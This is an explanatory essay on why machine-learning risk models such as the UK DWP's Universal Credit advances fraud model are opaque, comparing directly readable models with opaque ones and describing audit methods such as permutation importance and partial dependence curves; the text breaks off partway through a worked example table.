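# How opaque machine-learning models are, and what audits of them can reveal

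## What makes a machine-learning model opaque

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer program fits to past cases so that it can turn facts about a new case into a prediction. Welfare offices use such models to choose which claims to check, tax authorities to choose which returns to audit, and lenders to decide who gets credit. Critics often call them black boxes, meaning that anyone can see the inputs and outputs but nobody can see how the model gets from one to the other. Researchers call a model opaque to a person who does not know how it reaches its outputs. Opacity has several causes and comes in degrees, and much of the public argument about black boxes fails to distinguish between the causes.

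A British model shows most of these sources of opacity. Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age, and new claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores these requests for fraud risk with a model described in its official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The department paid out 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department is also testing a model that picks out existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. In October, in an answer printed in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department had denied using AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That denial is consistent with its use of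 the advances model only if a check by staff before payment does not count as an investigation.

### From past cases to a risk score

An input is one fact that the model takes in, such as a claimant's age. DWP does not list its inputs, so take an invented model with two: x₁, the number of advances a person has asked for in the past year, and x₂, which is 1 if the bank account on the claim changed in the past month and 0 if it did not. A common form for such a model is

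score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + 0.6x₁ + 1.5x₂

The outer formula converts any value of z into a risk score between 0 and 1. Someone with two earlier requests and a new bank account has z = −0.3 and a score of about 0.43. With the old bank account, the same person has z = −1.8 and a score of about 0.14. The office flags a case and sends it to a member of staff if its score is above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, the office flags only the request with the new account. People choose the threshold, often considering how many cases the staff can handle.

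An official who wrote the rules by hand would have to pick the 0.6 and the 1.5, and would presumably have some reason for them. In fitting, a program picks the weights using past cases. The developer collects past requests with their recorded outcomes, 1 for fraud and 0 for no fraud, and chooses the general form of the function. The program starts with arbitrary weights, computes a score for every past case, measures the error between scores and outcomes, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this until further shifts no longer reduce the error. The usual measure of error, for a case with score p, is −log(p) if the case was fraud and −log(1 − p) if it was not, so a confident wrong score counts as a much larger error than a hesitant one. The program gives a new bank account a weight of 1.5 because that made the scores fit the records, without anyone deciding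 that it should count for that much.

A model is limited by the records it is trained on. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes the advances model as trained on DWP data about past fraudulent claims. But when the department checks the model's accuracy, it counts a referral as correct if staff then refused payment. If the training data follow the same convention, the model predicts refusals by staff, which are not quite the same as fraud.

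Even weights that a person can read need careful interpretation. Developers usually penalise large weights to stop the model from memorising its past cases, and changing the strength of that penalty can reverse which of two inputs has the larger weight. Developers also train the model to predict fraud, not to explain it, so a weight that improves predictions may be a poor guide to what causes fraud.

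### Secrecy, lack of training, and scale

Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), separated three sources of opacity. An institution may conceal how its system works, the reader may lack the technical training to understand it, or the learned model may work in a way that does not match how people, even experts, reason. These sources often occur together, but addressing one does little to address the others.

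Secrecy is the first reason the advances model is opaque. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 fields that the department had redacted from the transparency record. DWP withholds the model's architecture, the description of its training data, how often staff use it, and even its name. The department relies on section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets public bodies withhold information if releasing it could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. This concern is reasonable, because a fraudster who knew that a new bank account added 1.5 to the score would keep the old one.

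Still, the law can remedy secrecy without any mathematics, by requiring publication or, where publication would help fraudsters, confidential disclosure to an auditor or a court. It is harder to ensure that someone checks decisions to withhold information. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, points out in Trendall's article that people refused information under the Act can complain and seek enforcement. The transparency register borrows the Act's exemptions but offers no way to do either.

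If DWP published everything, most claimants, caseworkers and judges still could not read the code and columns of numbers. This is Burrell's second source of opacity. Education would help in the long run, but for a claimant who has already been refused, the practical remedy is someone who can read the material for them, such as an expert witness. The two-input formula above is opaque in the same way to a reader who does not know the number e, but ten minutes of explanation would fix that.

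Opacity that comes from a model's scale is harder to remedy, because neither a court order to disclose the model nor a course in statistics removes it. Suppose a model combines several hundred inputs through a thousand small decision trees, so that the effect of a new bank account depends on the claimant's age, and the effect of age depends on another input. An expert with the complete file can recompute any score and still be unable to say what the model responds to. Burrell traces the problem to "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality", meaning the fitting of very many numbers at once, with no requirement that they correspond to reasons a person would recognise. Either the developer chooses a model whose structure people can read directly, or somebody has to compute summaries of how the unreadable one behaves.

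No outsider knows which of these the advances model needs. DWP discloses only that it is "a supervised binary classifier", a model fitted to cases with known outcomes that sorts new cases into two classes. That description fits both the two-weight formula and a neural network with millions of weights. For now, the model is a black box to outsiders because of DWP's disclosure policy, and they can only guess whether its mathematics is also opaque.

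A model can also be opaque because data about the people it assesses are missing, a cause that Burrell's list leaves out. Claimants may skip the equality questions on the Universal Credit form, and too few of those whom the model rated high-risk had answered them to meet DWP's 70% minimum. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department therefore measured only one characteristic that equality law protects, age, and could not measure race or sex. Amnesty International, in evidence that Trendall quotes, wrote that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". To test for discrimination by race or sex, the department would have to collect the missing data about claimants, because neither disclosing the model nor having experts study its weights would supply them.

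### The algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel examines what even skilled builders may not know about their own systems, leaving aside secrecy and lack of training. Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the system ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used.

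A system can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not known about. They understood the algorithm, but the code was doing something slightly different. Run transparency can fail even when the code is right. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, corrupting the data in a way that reading the program would not reveal. Similarly, an income field in a benefits office's system might arrive blank one night and reach the model as a zero. The claimant would get a high score, and only a log of that run would show why.

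Creel also puts biased training records under this heading, such as arrest counts that reflect where police make arrests. That example seems to fit poorly, since skewed records affect every run alike.

As Creel notes, the word "algorithm" can mean at least two things when applied to learned models: the procedure that does the learning and the decision procedure it produces. Builders generally understand the learning procedure, which is often a textbook method, but they tend to lack functional transparency of the decision procedure. They can follow one case through a neural network, unit by unit, and arrive at the right output without knowing why the network sorts cases as it does.

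Creel disagrees with Paul Humphreys's earlier suggestion that a computation becomes transparent once someone can, in principle, slow it down and examine every step. Creel replies that examining a long enough program would take more than a human lifetime, and that tracing one path tells us little about the whole. A system might have a single path that is easy to follow, such as one that ends at once in an error message, and be impenetrable everywhere else. The second reply matters more for public decisions. An office can have a complete trace of one claimant's score without understanding how the model generally behaves. It can also understand the general behaviour well but have no record of the run that a claimant is complaining about.

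### Whether outside audits could open up the training

The argument from paradoxical transparency starts from the premise that if nobody can read a large learned model, its builders cannot read it either. The programmers of ordinary software wrote its instructions and know roughly what each is for, while an outsider faces a mass of code in which it is easy to hide something. Publishing the code does not remove the programmers' advantage, because few people read it. In OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, security flaws present from the start had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. A learned model's complexity is in its weights, which mean as little to its builders as to outsiders. The builders' only remaining advantage is knowing how they collected and cleaned the training cases, and which inputs and type of model they chose.

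Those matters are comparatively easy to inspect. Training code is short, because the learning algorithms come ready-made in software libraries. Training also tends to happen on separate machines from the live service, so a law could target it specifically. A company would struggle to claim code that everybody uses as a trade secret. On this view, compulsory outside audits could make model training more open than software development has been, and researchers who try to translate a model's workings into human reasons are wasting their effort.

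The argument about training is persuasive. An auditor who learns that "fraud" in the records means "refused by staff", or that the team threw out every case with a missing address, has learned something important without reading the model's weights. But outsiders can examine a model as well as its builders only if they have equal access, which the audit law is supposed to provide. Until it does, only those who hold the model can score as many invented claimants as they like and compare real scores with real outcomes. The argument about trade secrets does not apply to DWP, whose ground for withholding information is crime. And if a model's value has moved from its code to its data, then the data need guarding, and in a benefits office they are also people's personal records.

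The argument is much less helpful for understanding the finished model. It includes the model's predictions among the things to audit, but an auditor could approve every step of the training and still be unable to explain why the model flags one request and passes another. The builder couldn't explain it either, so the claimant would still have no explanation. To dismiss this problem, the argument relies on the assumption that people could have programmed by hand any model they can follow, so useful models must be unreadable. The two-weight formula is a small counterexample because people can follow it but couldn't have arrived at its weights without the data. The argument also relies on the example of language models with 175 billion weights or more. A fraud model that uses the fields of a benefit claim may be much smaller, and whether it has to be unreadable needs to be checked case by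 case.

### Opaque to whom

Humphreys later defined opacity as relative to a person and a time. By this definition, which Creel quotes, a process is opaque to someone who does not, at that time, know all of its "epistemically relevant elements." Which elements are relevant depends on what the person is trying to find out, and that differs among the people around a benefits model.

A claimant wants to know why the office picked their request and whether any of the data is wrong. DWP's privacy policy says it may use AI on claimants' data to detect fraud, but this doesn't tell a claimant that a model flagged their request. When staff approve a flagged request, the usual effect on the claimant is a delay, which DWP puts at a median of one day.

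The caseworker wants to know what to look at, but DWP deliberately keeps the model opaque to its staff. It sends them a mixture of high-risk requests and control cases, gives them no risk rating, and does not tell them that the model made the referral. This is a sensible guard against human bias, since a caseworker who knew that a computer had flagged a case might keep looking until they found fraud. But it also means that the caseworker, the only person who handles the case, cannot tell the claimant why it was selected.

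An auditor who studies thousands of cases at once can learn a lot about a model without examining its internals. Using only referrals and their outcomes, DWP found that its model was more likely to refer requests from non-UK nationals than from UK nationals, although staff refused the two groups' referred requests at equivalent rates. The model also referred requests from some age groups more often, and those referrals were correct less often. The department concluded that the model was not working as well as expected and promised to retrain it. Its analysts can therefore see fairly clearly who gets flagged and how often wrongly, at least for the few characteristics they could measure. They cannot tell from the counts why the model over-selects those age groups.

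A court would ask whether the decision was lawful and what reasons supported it. For an advance, that decision is the caseworker's. DWP says claimants can appeal it in the standard way, with no separate process for the model. A judge could therefore find the reasons for a refusal clear without considering why the request went to the caseworker.

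## Models that can be read directly

A developer can avoid the opacity that comes from scale by choosing a directly readable model, whose structure shows how each input changes the score. There are only a few common forms, most of them old. For many kinds of public data, the usual objection that these models predict less well now looks doubtful, although results from the past year have given it some new support. Where the objection holds, an office must choose between catching more fraud and being able to say why it picked someone.

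### Points, weights and questions

A scorecard gives each fact a whole number of points and flags a case when the total reaches a set level. The invented model for benefit advances has a weight of 0.6 for each earlier request and 1.5 for a new bank account. Dividing both weights by 0.3 gives a scorecard with 2 points for each earlier request, 5 points for a new account, and a flag at 9 points or more. This scorecard makes the same decisions as the formula at a threshold of 0.4, and a caseworker can apply it by hand. Some American courts use a public scorecard before trial, the Public Safety Assessment, which has nine inputs, including age at arrest and earlier failures to appear.

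Weights rarely divide so neatly. *Psychological AI* describes a method called select-regress-and-round for predicting whether defendants will turn up in court. It picks a few inputs, fits a regression, and then rounds the weights. When the outcome is very uncertain, the later decimals mostly reflect chance patterns in the past cases, so dropping them may do no harm and can even improve predictions.

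Logistic regression is the same sum without the rounding, and the original two-input formula is an example of it. Its weights act on the odds, meaning the chance of fraud divided by the chance of no fraud. A new account adds 1.5 to z, which multiplies the odds by e^1.5, about 4.5, for everybody, but the effect on the score depends on the person's starting score. For someone with two earlier requests, the score rises from 0.14 to 0.43, and for someone with none, it rises from 0.05 to 0.18. A reader who can see every number will still misread the model if they take the 1.5 as a fixed rise in risk.

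A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions. Here the first question would be whether the bank account is new. If it is, the tree flags anyone with two or more earlier requests, and if it isn't, anyone with five or more. A rule list puts the same rules in order: if the account is new and there are at least two earlier requests, flag; otherwise, if there are at least five, flag; otherwise, pass. Both give the same decisions as the scorecard. Each person follows a single path, so the reason for a flag fits in one sentence. Trees lose this advantage as they grow, since a tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 endpoints.

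Small trees have a reputation for predicting poorly, partly because of CART, the 1984 program that made them popular. CART picks the best single question, splits the cases, and then picks the next question within each group. It later prunes branches, but it never checks whether a different first question would have led to a better tree. Leo Breiman, one of its inventors, gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the B applies to CART and not to trees in general. Newer programs search for the best small tree as a whole, and find accurate ones within seconds or minutes even on large datasets. Rudin is not a neutral source, since her group at Duke University helped write several of these programs, but she is right to distinguish a type of model from one program for fitting it.

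### One curve per input

Logistic regression can only draw straight lines. If age is an input, each extra year must move z by the same amount in the same direction. Rudin knows of no model in criminal justice or healthcare where that would be appropriate. The risk of reoffending, for instance, falls with age and then levels off. A generalised additive model solves this by replacing each weight with a curve. With some pairs of inputs added, its form is

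g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

On the left, y is the recorded outcome, 1 or 0, and E[y] is the average outcome the model predicts for people with the given inputs. This average is the probability p that y is 1. The function g sets the scale on which the parts add up. If g(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), the parts add up to the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression. If g(p) = p, they add up to the score itself.

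On the right, b is a starting value that is the same for everyone. Each f_i is a curve for one input, such as age, with the input's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. Each f_ij is a grid for two inputs, usually drawn as a heat map, that shows what the pair contributes beyond the two separate curves. To explain a person's score, the reader finds that person's value on each chart and adds up the contributions. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no grids.

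An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that borrows its fitting method from gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. In the main stage, however, each tree can use only one input. The program cycles through the inputs repeatedly, making a tiny correction for each. It then adds together all the trees that use age to produce one curve for age, and does the same for every other input. Next, it finds the pairs of inputs that best account for the remaining errors and fits a grid to each pair. Because trees that use the same input can be added together, a few dozen charts can represent thousands of trees exactly. Amsterdam chose this kind of model for its welfare applications.

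### A small model read aloud

Consider an invented model that picks welfare recipients for investigation:

Score = 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10A + 0.05Y + 0.15LA

L is 1 if the person reported income late, A is 1 if their address changed, and Y is 1 if they are under 27. Each is 0 otherwise. The office flags anyone who scores above 0.40.

Read aloud, the model goes as follows. Everyone starts at 0.10. Late reporting adds 0.20, a changed address adds 0.10, and being under 27 adds 0.05. Anyone who both reported late and changed address gets a further 0.15. In the general form, g leaves the score unchanged, b is 0.10, each input has a very short curve with two points on it, and the joint term 0.15LA is the only grid. There are eight possible people:

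| Income late | Address changed | Score at 27 or over | Score under 27 | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 | 0.15 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.20 | 0.25 | No |
| Yes | No | 0.30 | 0.35 | No |
| Yes | Yes | 0.55 | 0.60 | Yes |

Because of the joint term, a changed address adds 0.10 to the score of people who report on time and 0.25 to the score of people who report late. Without the term, an older person who reported late and moved would score exactly 0.40 and pass, while a younger one would score 0.45 and face an investigation. With the term, both score well over the threshold. At this threshold, the model flags only people who reported late and moved, and it flags all of them regardless of age.

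The 0.20 beside L is less solid than it looks. Suppose the developer had recorded S = 1 for people who stayed at the same address, instead of A = 1 for people who moved. The same model would then read

Score = 0.20 + 0.35L − 0.10S + 0.05Y − 0.15LS

Everyone's score is unchanged, but the weight on late reporting has risen from 0.20 to 0.35 because it now describes people who moved. Software for additive models often settles this by convention, centring each chart on the average past case. Where a model has joint terms, a reader learns more from people's total scores, as in the table, than from any single weight.

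### Whether accuracy requires opacity

Breiman wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and he called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Bruce Hoadley, who commented on the paper, had seen the opposite while designing credit scores at Fair Isaac. As Rudin recounts, his models performed equally well on test cases with 27 characteristics or 36, and nothing he did to make them more complicated helped. His large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built on the same data. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception.

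The doubt reached a wider public through COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared it with a linear model with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions. The data covered 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and whether each reoffended within two years. The two-input model performed almost the same as COMPAS, which has 137 inputs. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports an accuracy of 65.4% for COMPAS and 66.6% for a logistic regression with seven inputs.

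This result is weaker evidence about readability than its fame suggests, because Dressel and Farid may well have compared two simple models. The company keeps COMPAS secret, so outsiders don't know whether it is complicated. *Psychological AI* notes that it could be an ordinary weighted sum. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out that relatively few of the changeable risk factors COMPAS collects information on contribute to its overall risk score.

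A better test gives a readable and an opaque model the same inputs. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, did this with the Broward County data, drawing 1,000 defendants as test cases and repeating the exercise 1,000 times. Logistic regression with seven inputs classified between 65.0% and 70.3% of them correctly, and gradient-boosted trees between 65.7% and 71.0%. The boosted trees also gave slightly more reliable probabilities. Judging by the middle of each range, the opaque model was more accurate by about 0.7 of a percentage point. That difference may not be negligible to everyone. Holsinger and colleagues, discussing the similarly narrow gap between COMPAS and untrained people, object that "just barely" probably matters to the people the predictions are about.

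The percentage of correct classifications is also a crude measure. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested predictions of violent rearrest, which happened to 11% of their sample. COMPAS and their own logistic regression were both right 89% of the time, the same as predicting that nobody would be rearrested. For a benefits office with staff for a few hundred checks, how well a model ranks cases matters more. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends gets at least as high a score as a randomly chosen person who doesn't.

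On two other datasets, Lin and colleagues added ten inputs, such as employment and substance use, to the original five. The share of correct classifications hardly changed, but the ranking of people by risk improved. In one dataset, the half of the sample that the expanded model rated riskiest contained 80% of the people who later returned to prison, compared with 74% for the tool already in use. This is a good reason to collect more inputs but not to use an opaque model, since the expanded model was still a logistic regression.

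Opaque methods had their best chance in the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, report. The organisers gave researchers data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables for each, collected from a child's birth to age nine. For half of the families they also released six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. They received valid predictions from 160 teams, and scored them on families whose outcomes no team had seen. The measure was

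R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of predicting the average)

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving every family the same average. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression with four inputs did only slightly worse and beat many of the entries. Its inputs were the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

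The teams used different techniques, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and nearly all of them mispredicted the same families. That suggests the data or the unpredictability of life itself limited their accuracy. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues later interviewed 40 families from the study in depth, and the families' stories suggested sources of unpredictability that may apply broadly. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² is hard to compare across yes/no outcomes of different frequency, which matters here because eviction affected 6% of families and job training 23%. Salganik and colleagues acknowledge that benefits records also differ from research surveys, and they advise policymakers to check, in their own setting,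 whether a complex model beats a simple one by enough to justify the effort of building and understanding it.

### Why there are so many good models

These results have a common explanation, which starts from another of Breiman's observations. For many datasets, very different models make about the same number of errors. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within a small margin θ of the best:

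error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

If the best model misclassifies 32% of past cases and θ is 0.01, every model that misclassifies at most 33% belongs to the set. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set as a share of all the models under consideration. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* illustrates how easily such models turn up, with an experiment on the COMPAS data that generated 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions from just six yes/no inputs.

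If there are many good models, some of them are probably simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) makes this precise. Simple functions can approximate complicated ones, much as a smooth curve can run close to a wiggly one. Under suitable assumptions, then, if the set of good models (the Rashomon set) fills a large enough region among the complicated functions, it also contains a simple model that is nearly as accurate. A large Rashomon set can therefore show that such a model exists before anyone has found it.

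*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that the set is often large for data about people because of noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes that no input accounts for. For example, whether someone reoffends may depend on whether they happen to find a job.

Noise makes measured errors more variable. If a model gets 10% of cases wrong and chance then flips one outcome in five, the model appears wrong in 26% of cases. The variance of a yes/no error with rate e is e(1 − e), so it rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

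Higher variance makes performance on past cases a worse guide to new ones. For the models in the Rashomon set, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error − measured error ≤ (2/3n) log(|R|/δ) + √((2σ²/n) log(|R|/δ))

where n is the number of past cases, |R| the number of models in the set and σ² the largest variance among them. In the example, if nothing else changes, the second term grows by nearly half.

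A careful analyst notices the gap on held-out cases and switches to simpler models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to four real datasets and using a standard procedure to choose the depth of a decision tree. The more noise they added, the shallower the best tree became.

A larger share of models is good in a simpler class than in a more complex one. Experiments on 19 datasets showed this, and it has been proved for decision trees under certain assumptions: as trees get deeper, the number of bad ones grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones. Because the simpler class has so many good models, an even simpler model is likely to do well too.

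Rudin argues that large neural networks are far ahead on noise-free problems, such as recognizing a chair in a picture, where the same picture always has the same answer, but that all methods perform similarly on noisy problems. Her own example is a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from records going back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because the power company's engineers could read the regression, they spotted problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved the predictions.

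By this argument, a simple model is likely but not guaranteed. The Rashomon ratio is hard to measure, and can look artificially small if the developer describes the models redundantly. The argument also concerns only random noise. If staff wrongly refuse one group of claimants more often than another, the errors form a pattern, which a readable model will learn as readily as an opaque one.

Semenova and colleagues found that noise tends to increase disagreement between equally good models about individual cases. The same noise that lets an office choose a readable model therefore also makes it more likely that a given claimant would have passed under an equally accurate model that the developer happened not to pick. Reading the chosen model can show why it flagged the claimant, but not why the office should prefer it to the others.

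### Pretrained networks for tables

Rudin wrote in July 2025 that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems and that they can't. TabPFN and its successors, a new kind of neural network, test that claim. They learn in advance from a large collection of artificial tables, which their developers generate from simulated chains of cause and effect. An office then supplies its whole table of past cases together with the new case, and the network returns a prediction without being fitted to that office's data.

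Such a model is almost nothing like a scorecard. It has no weight for a new bank account, because the same fixed network is used for hospitals and banks, and how it treats an input depends on the past cases supplied with it. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), which may be the first study of the network's internal computations, found some interpretable structure in them. These findings are still far from enough to tell a claimant what counted against them.

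The networks do predict well. *TabTune* (2025) reports typical accuracy gains of 2 to 4 percentage points over strong boosted trees. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, on 49 datasets. TabPFN averaged 0.854 and XGBoost 0.828, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.010 to 0.047. In the benchmark ranking of *TabPFN-3* (2026), the slower "Thinking" version of the latest model ranks first, with an Elo rating of 1723. AutoGluon, a system given four hours per task, is rated 1641. Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much. The 82-point lead corresponds to winning about 62% of pairings, and the margins of error overlap.

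Averages over mixed benchmarks are weak evidence about performance on noisy data, since some of the datasets are nearly noise-free. Credit default is a better test because it depends on chance events in people's lives. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost, the strongest conventional method in the comparison, on 13 of 14 default datasets. This is some evidence against the claim that all methods perform similarly on noisy problems.

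Results on medical data are more mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (October 2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on small datasets about diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885), but lower on two collections of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792). So even the newest opaque model is not reliably the most accurate, and its average rank does not show whether it will be the most accurate on a particular office's data.

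All these comparisons are with boosted trees, which are themselves opaque, so the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model has to be inferred. If a good additive model roughly matches boosted trees on noisy data, as the older evidence suggests, then choosing it over a pretrained network might lower an office's accuracy by 2 to 4 points on average, or 200 to 400 more errors in 10,000 requests. Rudin's theory can allow for a gap of that size by setting θ at 0.04 instead of 0.01, but then the disagreement is about how many more errors a public authority should accept to have a model it can read, which mathematics can't settle. An office can at least measure the difference by fitting both kinds of model to its own records, and publish the result.

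### Where readable forms stop being readable

The form of a model does not guarantee that anyone can read it. Rudin's informal standard is that a simple model fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. An additive model with 300 inputs has 300 curves and 44,850 possible pairs of inputs. A patient reader can follow any one chart, but nobody can keep them all in mind. Experiments are needed to test whether people understand even the short models. Long lists of inputs also create more chances for mistakes. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* warns that a questionnaire with up to 137 variables, entered by hand, is prone to typing errors and missing answers. An affected person would have to check every entry to find them.

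Correlated inputs make even a tiny model's weights hard to interpret. Suppose people who report income late nearly always miss appointments too. A model that puts a weight of 0.4 on lateness and none on missed appointments will give almost the same scores as one that puts 0.2 on each, or one that puts 0.6 on lateness and −0.2 on missed appointments. Read literally, the last model rewards people for missing appointments. All three fit the data almost equally well, so the weights the claimant sees may depend on a detail of the fitting program.

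Correlation can also hide an effect that a reader is looking for. In the small welfare model, being under 27 adds just 0.05 and never changes a decision. But if 30% of recipients under 27 both reported late and moved, compared with 10% of older ones, the office will flag young people three times as often. The formula doesn't show this difference because it depends on the population. To find it, somebody has to run the model on real cases and count how many people in each age group it flags.

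Finally, an input may itself be the output of an opaque model. If a scorecard gives 12 points for "high vendor risk score", a reader can see the points but not how the vendor's model produced the score. The same problem arises when developers turn case notes or photographs into embeddings, which are long rows of numbers computed by a neural network. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) compared models that take such rows as inputs. On the longest rows, plain logistic regression averaged 87.2% accuracy and TabPFN 85.8%, although TabPFN's probabilities were more reliable. The logistic regression's weights can be read directly, but they apply to quantities such as "the 212th number in the row", which no caseworker could explain to a claimant.

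## Finding which inputs a model relies on overall

When a model is too large to read, an auditor who can run it can still find out which inputs it relies on. The auditor changes one input across a table of real cases, leaves the others alone, and measures the change in the model's accuracy, scores or decisions. The choice of measure matters because the same input can be important for one and irrelevant for another.

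### Shuffling one input

Permutation importance requires the model, a table of cases and the recorded outcome of each case. The auditor measures the model's error on the table, then shuffles one column, such as days since the last income report, so that its values no longer carry any information about the people they are listed beside. The auditor then scores everyone again and measures how much the error has grown. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but it works for any model.

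Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the result as a ratio called model reliance:

model reliance = error after shuffling / error before shuffling

If a model misclassifies 200 of 1,000 past claims, and 300 after one input's values are shuffled among the claims, its reliance on that input is 300/200, or 1.5. A value of 1 means shuffling doesn't change the number of errors. Because the result of a single shuffle depends on chance, Fisher and colleagues average over all pairs of people, giving each person everyone else's value in turn.

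The result is one number per input. It doesn't show whether an input, such as late reporting, raises or lowers the score. It also depends on what counts as fraud in the records.

Permutation importance can also miss unfair treatment. Suppose a model adds 0.05 to the score of everyone whose surname begins with a vowel, and surnames have nothing to do with fraud or with any other input. Shuffling the surnames moves the extra points from some people to others, and the error on new cases stays about the same. The model's reliance on surnames is then about 1, even though the model treats people differently because of their surnames. To catch this, an auditor has to measure changes in the scores themselves.

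### Effect curves

A partial dependence curve shows how the average score changes with one input, and it needs no recorded outcomes. The auditor sets everyone's age to 20, say, and averages the scores, then does the same for 21, 22 and so on. For an input j and a value x,

PD(x) = (1/n) Σ f(person i, with input j set to x)

where f is the model and n the number of people. Plotting the same calculation for each person separately gives individual curves, and the partial dependence curve is their average.

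A partial dependence curve can hide an input's effects because it averages over everyone in the data. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) describes a model that multiplies two inputs, each centred on zero. The partial dependence curve for the first input is flat, even though raising that input raises the score of everyone whose second input is positive and lowers the score of everyone whose second input is negative. The individual curves would show both effects.

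Partial dependence also scores people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work history. Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects, avoids most of these by moving people only short distances. The program cuts the range of ages into narrow intervals. For the interval from 30 to 32, it takes only the people who really are that age, scores each of them as a 30-year-old and as a 32-year-old, and averages the differences. It then adds up these averages from the youngest interval to the oldest:

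ALE(x) = Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i [f(z_k, other inputs of i) − f(z_(k−1), other inputs of i)] − constant

The first sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains x, and the second runs over the n_k people in interval k, which extends from z_(k−1) to z_k. The constant centres the curve on zero.

Apley tested both kinds of curve on 200 simulated cases in which two inputs were nearly equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂². For a fitted decision tree, the partial dependence curve was much too high at small values of x₁, because it averaged in predictions for cases with a small x₁ and a large x₂, and the data contained no such cases. The accumulated curve stayed close to the true effect. But the two methods gave nearly identical curves for boosted trees that predicted who earned over $50,000 from the census records of 30,162 Americans. An auditor can draw both curves and treat a large difference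 as a warning that partial dependence is relying on unrealistic cases. Neither curve is safe to read alone when the effect of one input depends strongly on another. If the two inputs in Apley's multiplying model are correlated, the accumulated curve is U-shaped while the partial dependence curve remains flat, and Apley doubts that either means much without a chart of the two inputs' joint effect.

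### Giving everyone the same value

The set-everyone test applies partial dependence to decisions by replacing the score with 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, journalists Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe running it on a model that Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for investigation. They made two copies of the training data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, scored both, and compared the shares of people above the high-risk threshold.

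The set-everyone test isolates the gender field because everything else about each person stays the same. In a plain comparison of real men with real women, a gap between the groups may come from other differences, such as age, rather than from the gender field.

The results can differ between scores and decisions, as in the small welfare model, which flags people who both reported income late and changed address. Suppose 90% of recipients reported late and 10% changed address, independently. Then the office flags the 9% who did both.

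| Input | Average rise in score from setting it to 1 instead of 0 | Flagged if everyone has 0 | Flagged if everyone has 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported late (L) | 0.215 | 0% | 10% |
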